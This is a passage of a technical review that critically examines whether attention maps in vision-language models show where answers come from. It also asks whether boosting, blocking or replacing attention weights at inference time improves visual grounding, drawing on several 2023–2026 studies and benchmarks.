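Deleting pixels hides part of the scene before the vision encoder processes it, but an attention map ranks image tokens after the encoder has mixed information between them. If an answer about a dog came from a token beside the dog, a map highlighting that token would correctly show which token the model used, but deleting the pixels beneath it might not change the answer.

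Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, looked for such displaced information without measuring attention. They gave the CLIP encoder a picture and a description, then added noise to the picture, which lowered the similarity score $s$ between the two. Next they restored one token's vector in one layer from the clean run and measured how much of the loss this repaired:

$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

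A token with a $\Gamma$ of 1 repairs the entire loss by itself. Over 100 pictures, $\Gamma$ correlated at only 0.062 with the overlap between the token's patch and the box around the described object. Kumar S and colleagues also tested six larger models with two ways of corrupting the picture, and the correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. They concluded that influential tokens often lie outside the object.

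Their measure of overlap makes this conclusion less secure. They divide the area that the patch and the box share by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of just 0.05. One of their examples of a mismatch, a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could lie completely inside the object's box. Overlap also varies with the size of the box, so combining pictures with large and small objects could weaken the correlation. Their better evidence is that several influential tokens had no overlap with the box.

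### Removing parts of the picture and the question together

To deal with answers that the text can supply, Ky and colleagues propose removing patches and words at the same time. Their measure, Synergistic Faithfulness, compares the joint effect with the separate ones. If $I_k$ and $T_k$ are the top-ranked shares of the picture and the text, its deletion half is

$$f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

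The other half applies the same idea but adds patches and words to blank inputs. Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.95, and removing the dog from the picture, the word "dog" from the question, or both lowers it to 0.50. The score is 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.95 = 0.45, which reflects that the model needed the picture and the word together.

However, Synergistic Faithfulness doesn't solve the problem that motivated it. Suppose the confidence of the model that can answer from either the picture or the text drops from 1 to 0.5 only when the relevant parts of both are removed. An accurate map scores 0.5 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −0.5. A map that marks only irrelevant patches and words scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 and ranks higher. The score measures how far the marked parts of the picture and the question work together, which is narrower than whether the model used them.

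Ky and colleagues used it to compare eight explanation methods on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Random maps averaged 0.073. Attention rollout averaged 0.101, and AttnLRP, which traces an answer's score back through the layers, averaged 0.102. Two methods designed for vision-language models, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, averaged only 0.081. Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. The advantage over random maps was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between questions (standard deviation 0.10 to 0.14). They didn't test an ordinary attention map. The methods they group as attention-based all combine information across layers, and two of the three use more than the attention weights.

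They also ranked the methods twice, once by removing only patches and once by removing only words, and found almost no agreement between the two rankings (a rank correlation of −0.06). They see this as evidence that tests break down when they alter only one kind of input. A simpler explanation is that a method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words.

### Why the results conflict

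Attention sinks account for some of the poor results. If a map's brightest patches are sinks in a blank wall, deleting them removes little of the evidence for the answer. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) reports that when the peak of the average attention map missed the object in COCO photographs, it landed on a sink 90% to 100% of the time. Masking the sinks raised the share of peaks that landed on the object by 13 to 50 percentage points. The correction by Zhang and colleagues had a similar effect in Qwen3-VL-4B, the model with the weakest attention scores in *AnswerMap*. *AnswerMap* did not remove sinks from the attention maps it tested.

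*Bits, Not Boxes* also gives the best evidence that correcting attention helps in deletion tests. Its method, WhereBits, scores image tokens by comparing their attention under the question with their attention under a generic prompt, so tokens don't score high just because they get high attention under both. On a combined test of deleting and adding regions, it had an average rank of 1.1 among the methods compared. In all 20 settings, it beat Chefer and colleagues' relevancy method, which easily beat raw attention in *AnswerMap*. Attention weights thus seem to contain considerably more information about what an answer depends on than a raw map shows. However, ranks don't show how large the effect on the answers was.

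The choice of heads could make a similar difference. In Park and colleagues' illustrated examples, the attention map stayed on the named object when they kept only 20 selected heads. When they masked those heads instead, attention to the object disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place. *AnswerMap* selected localisation heads separately for each picture, and deleting the region those heads marked did no better than random deletion. But Kang and colleagues had found that heads selected this way are much worse at locating objects than a fixed set. Nobody has run *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on a fixed set of localisation heads.

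Selecting a good layer helps only if the model uses the evidence that layer attends to. Liu and colleagues found deep layers that attended to the evidence even when the answer was wrong, and deleting the evidence can't change an answer that never depended on it. This is one reason *AnswerMap* and Xiong and colleagues tested only answers that were initially correct. Mann and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues instead measured accuracy over all questions, which combines correct answers that the mask made wrong with wrong answers that it happened to make correct.

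Training probably explains much of the large effect in Zhu and colleagues' test. The grounder had to pass useful image content to the model, and its reward favoured maps that fell on the relevant objects. An ordinary language model's attention has no such target. An and colleagues saw a smaller effect in the same direction when their reinforcement learning method, NAS-PO, made answers more sensitive to the deletion of attended patches. Neither result is strong evidence about models without this training.

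The remaining conflict concerns what counts as success. Attention rollout was among the best methods in Ky and colleagues' benchmark, but it did about as well as randomly chosen cells in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test and worse than marking the whole image in Xiong and colleagues' X-ray test. The studies used different models and pictures, and they also measured different things. Ky and colleagues scored rankings of patches and words together, so a method could gain by identifying the important words in the question. *AnswerMap* deleted the highest-ranked eighth of the picture and left the question intact, while Xiong and colleagues required a compact region in the right place. The last two tests come closer to measuring which part of a picture an answer came from, and rollout did poorly on both.

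## Whether raising attention to the image improves grounding

If a vision-language model answers wrongly because it gives the image too little attention, raising that attention should correct some of its answers. Several researchers have tested this at inference time and reported better scores, often concluding that the model had given the image too little attention. But an attention head's weights must sum to 1, so giving more weight to the image leaves less for the rest of the input.

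### What a boost does to the weights

Attention boosting multiplies the weights on chosen tokens by a factor $\beta$ and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If $s$ is the image attention share in one head, the new share is

$$s' = \frac{\beta s}{(1 - s) + \beta s}$$

Suppose the image has a share of 0.05 and $\beta$ is 25. Multiplying the image's weights by $\beta$ raises their sum to 1.25, while the other weights still sum to 0.95. Dividing by the total, 2.20, gives the image a share of 0.57. Its share therefore grows by a factor of about 11 rather than 25, and no value of $\beta$ could raise that factor above 20, because the share can't exceed 1. All the other tokens keep only 45% of their former weight.

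The effect depends on how much attention a head already gave the image. The same $\beta$ raises the image's share from 1% to 20% in one head and from 50% to 96% in another. The proportions within the image stay the same, so a visual sink that already held most of the image's attention also gets most of the increase.

### PAI and OPERA

*Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) introduced PAI, an early boosting method. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), PAI raises attention to all image tokens uniformly. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) credits PAI with a notable reduction in hallucination, but reports that models hallucinate when they focus too heavily on either the text or the image, and proposes balancing the two.

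*OPERA* (2023) is often grouped with PAI, but it doesn't change the attention weights. It is based on the observation that hallucinations tend to occur when a model attends to a few "summary tokens" in the text and neglects the image tokens. It lowers the scores of continuations that show this pattern, and it can go back and choose different words. Its success suggests that the pattern is a useful warning sign, but the method doesn't test whether more attention to the image would have helped.

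Later methods are more selective. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) strengthens attention to salient parts of the image and weakens some heads' attention to the system prompt and neighbouring text. *BOS Summary* changes the content of the attention sink so that the attention it already receives brings in a summary of the image. A model could then take in more visual information without giving image tokens a larger share of its attention.

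### Boosting the right source at the right word

Gupta and colleagues tested boosting on photographs whose captions misstate how two objects are arranged. In one example, the caption puts a pizza to the left of a bottle, and the model has to state the relation in the image and then the one in the caption. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "left" for both. On average, it attended mainly to the caption while writing both relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did much better on this task, attended most to the image while writing the first relation and most to the caption while writing the second.

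The experimenters compared two attention boosts, both applied in every layer and head. A constant boost raised attention to the image throughout the response. A targeted boost raised attention to the image at the first token of the image relation, and to the caption at the first token of the caption relation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and boost | Relation in the image | Relation in the caption | Both |
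|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | 24.3 | 54.1 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, constant | 15.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, targeted | 52.9 | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, none | 31.3 | 63.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, constant | 31.8 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, targeted | 39.6 | 84.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 55.7 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, constant | 29.0 | 30.7 | 16.1 |
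| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, targeted | 59.3 | 87.6 | 53.4 |

In two of the three models, the constant boost lowered accuracy even on the image relation. It may have left the models with too little attention to the text they had already generated. In the earlier Fruit-Math task, blocking attention to previously generated tokens made LLaVA-OneVision-7B repeat itself, and the share of responses that named any fruit fell from 93.8% to 25.9%. But Gupta and colleagues report the constant boost only at the strength that suited the targeted boost, so a weaker constant boost might do less harm.

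The targeted gains hold across a wide range of $\beta$. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy on both relations stayed within 1.1 points of its maximum for every $\beta$ from 20 to 100. However, the method requires a fixed answer format, which the program uses to find where each relation begins. In an ordinary conversation, something else would have to determine when the model needs the image.

The gains are weaker evidence that LLaVA-OneVision-7B had underused the image. With a $\beta$ of 50, a head with the average image share of 7.6% would give the image 80%, and the caption's weight would fall to about a fifth of its original value. Suppressing a misleading caption might have helped even if the freed weight had gone to an attention sink. The prompt also included a statement that the caption and image disagreed, so once the model stopped copying the caption, it could have guessed the opposite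 relation. That guess would be right for the pizza even if the model didn't use the photograph.

Accuracy on the caption relation rose by 30 points, although the model already attended mainly to the caption there. If boosting the caption caused this gain, boosting can help even where the model already attends mainly to the right input. Alternatively, correcting the first relation may have corrected the second, since the model sometimes put the caption's relation in the wrong half of the sentence. The experimenters applied both boosts in the same run, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

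### Boosting attention to the parts that need counting

A boost can also target the relevant part of an image. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of generated pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures. On the edited ones, they averaged 49.5%, while people scored 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the edited pictures.

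In Qwen3-VL-8B, the last token's attention to each patch of the counted parts was, on average, 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 19.6% higher. This comparison can't show whether the extra attention caused the correct answers, because a conspicuous extra ear may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore raised the attention directly in 14 open models. They ranked the heads by how reliably their attention fell inside a human-drawn box around the counted parts, and changed only the top 5%, 7% or 10%. In those heads, they multiplied the attention weights on the counted parts by 2 or 3 before rescaling. Half of the 12 settings also hid the rest of the image from these heads. For each model, they report the best setting.

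Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points on multiple-choice questions, with gains ranging from 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings on the test pictures, which inflates these gains, and they call the figures an upper bound. If each setting independently changed 5% of the answers at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the best of 12 would still appear to gain about 1.5 points. The apparent gain would be smaller if the settings had similar effects, but a gain of 0.9 points is still little evidence of improvement.

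The pattern of changes is better evidence of improved grounding than their size. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by 4.0 points, and the share of correct answers rose by most of that amount. If the models had abandoned the usual number and guessed among the other three options, accuracy would have risen by only about 1.3 points, so the boosted models apparently read the count from the picture in some of these cases.

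Other changes worked at least as well. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across all 16 models. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised it by the same amount. Seven of the 14 boosted models did best with a setting that hid the rest of the picture from the selected heads, similar to the blur. For those models, the gain may come both from hiding the familiar animal and from increasing attention to its ears.

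### Blocking distracting image tokens

In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach, cutting off the text's access to parts of the image. They first tested whether highly attended tokens matter in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each image token, they took its strongest attention link with any text token in each layer and averaged these values over the layers. Blocking access to the 10% of image tokens with the highest averages cut the TextVQA score by more than half, while blocking the other 90% barely changed it.

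Their method selects tokens by how attention varies across layers. Tokens on a relevant object tend to have strong links in a few layers, while distracting tokens have irregular links throughout the network. If $d^l$ is a token's strongest link in layer $l$, the method computes

$$\text{Ent} = -\sum_{l} p^l \log p^l, \qquad p^l = \frac{d^l}{\sum_m d^m}$$

A token with all its attention in one layer has an entropy of 0, and one with equal attention in 32 layers has an entropy of 3.47. The program runs one extra decoding step to measure entropy, then stops the text from attending to the tokens with the highest values. It tries blocking several proportions of the tokens, from 10% to 90%, and keeps the one that most changes how widely attention spreads over the image. Image tokens can still attend to the blocked tokens, so some of the blocked tokens' content can reach the text indirectly.

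The table shows accuracy in LLaVA-1.5-7B on V*, RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) and CountBench (counting). The controls blocked the same proportion of tokens.

| Tokens blocked | V* (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | CountBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Random | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Lowest entropy | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| Highest entropy | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |

Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not help, so the choice of tokens matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved, from 78.5% to 84.8% on V* and from 68.5% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA. But the tokens that the method treats as most important were only slightly more necessary than random ones. Entropy may therefore be better at finding distracting tokens than at finding the evidence.

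Liu and colleagues also blocked tokens in order of average attention, tried nine proportions for each picture, and counted an answer as correct if any of the nine gave the right result. This gave 61.6% on RealWorldQA and 50.3% on CountBench. The practical method came within 1.1 points of both scores without using the right answers, which makes the size of its gains surprising. It ranks tokens differently, so the nine-try score isn't a strict upper limit, but a replication would be valuable.

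These gains don't show that the image had received too little attention overall. Suppose a head assigns 0.10 of its attention to relevant patches, 0.20 to distracting patches and 0.70 to text. Blocking the distracting patches and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the relevant patches' share to 0.125, but lowers the image's total share from 0.30 to 0.125. A model can therefore answer better with less attention on the image if its errors came from attending to the wrong patches.

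### Replacing learned weights with noise

If a model distributes its attention weights badly, replacing them should do little harm. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* tests three replacements for the learned attention scores: the vision encoder's attention maps, a measure of how much colour and edge detail each patch contains, and Gaussian noise. The main comparison used noise on four models and seven benchmarks. The models scored higher with noise than with their learned attention in 24 of the 28 cases, by up to 2.4 points.

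The noise replaced only part of the attention, however. The table shows accuracy on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn from 20 datasets.

| Model | Layers changed | Heads changed in each layer | Learned weights (%) | Noise in those heads (%) | Noise in all heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1–27 | 30% | 74.3 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18–23 | 60% | 48.7 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
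| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21–27 | 30% | 66.8 | 67.8 | 30.1 |

The choice of layers mattered as much as the choice of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell to 36.3% when the experimenters put the noise in layers 2 to 7 instead. They also chose the layers and heads by comparing scores on VMC-Bench itself, which biases the results in this table in favour of the noise.

They ranked heads by how much attention each gives to text, then replaced different bands of the ranking. They replaced the tenth of heads with the least attention to text only when they replaced all the heads. If the few heads that the model needs to read the image are in that tenth, most of these tests would have left them intact. The results are therefore compatible with the view that only some heads are informative.

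The version with the encoder's maps supports a narrower conclusion because those maps contain only weights between patches. They can replace attention among the image tokens but not attention from the words to the image, which is what a heat map usually shows.

The researchers also argue that models misdirect their attention. On POPE, they counted the strong attention links between image patches and found that 13.1% involved the object in question when the model answered correctly, compared with 4.2% when it answered incorrectly. Object size could explain this difference. A dog that fills much of the image covers more patches, so it has more links, and it is also easier to recognise.

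LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 2.0 points on VMC-Bench from random numbers that contain no information about the image, so a boosting method that gains about as much on a similar benchmark needs better evidence that it improved grounding. Gains also depend on the baseline. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.4% on POPE before the replacement, while Liu and colleagues report 85.4% for the unmodified model. Some apparent gains may only recover performance that a different prompt or scoring method would have given.

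### From a higher score to a diagnosis of neglect

To conclude that a model made errors because it neglected relevant parts of the image, researchers need to show that increasing attention to those parts corrected the errors, and that the same change elsewhere did not. They also need to choose their settings on different questions from the ones they test on, and to test on questions that a model can't answer well from the text alone.

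Benchmarks that need little vision are a poor test of grounding. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the MMMU exam questions did not fall when Chen and colleagues deleted most of its image tokens, so better use of the image is unlikely to explain why noise raises that score from 34.1% to 35.2%. If a model answers "yes" too often, any change that makes it answer "no" more often can raise its score on POPE, which uses yes/no questions. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions for this reason.

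| Study | How the settings were chosen | Control for the disturbance | Does the right answer conflict with the text or prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | On the test task, but a wide range worked | Same boost at every token, no irrelevant patches | Yes, with the caption |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Best of 12 for each model on the test pictures | No boost to irrelevant patches | Yes, with the usual count |
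| Liu and colleagues | By a rule that doesn't use the answers | Random and low-entropy tokens | Not by design |
| *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* | By comparing scores on a benchmark it also reports | Noise is one of the replacements | Not by design, on most benchmarks |

None of the four studies meets every requirement. Liu and colleagues come closest to meeting the requirement for controls, but their evidence points more to distraction by irrelevant patches than to neglect of the whole image. Alzahrani and colleagues have the best test questions, because a model that answers from memory will be wrong on every edited image.

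*CounterCount*'s pictures and boxes would also support a stricter experiment. Researchers could choose one setting per model using half of the pairs and test it on the other half. They would boost attention to the rabbit's ears in one run and to an equally large patch of its body in another, then repeat both runs on the unedited rabbit. If only the boost to the ears helped, and the model still counted two ears on the normal rabbit, the gain would come from evidence that the model had received but underused. If boosting the body helped as much, the gain could not be attributed to the extra attention to the ears.
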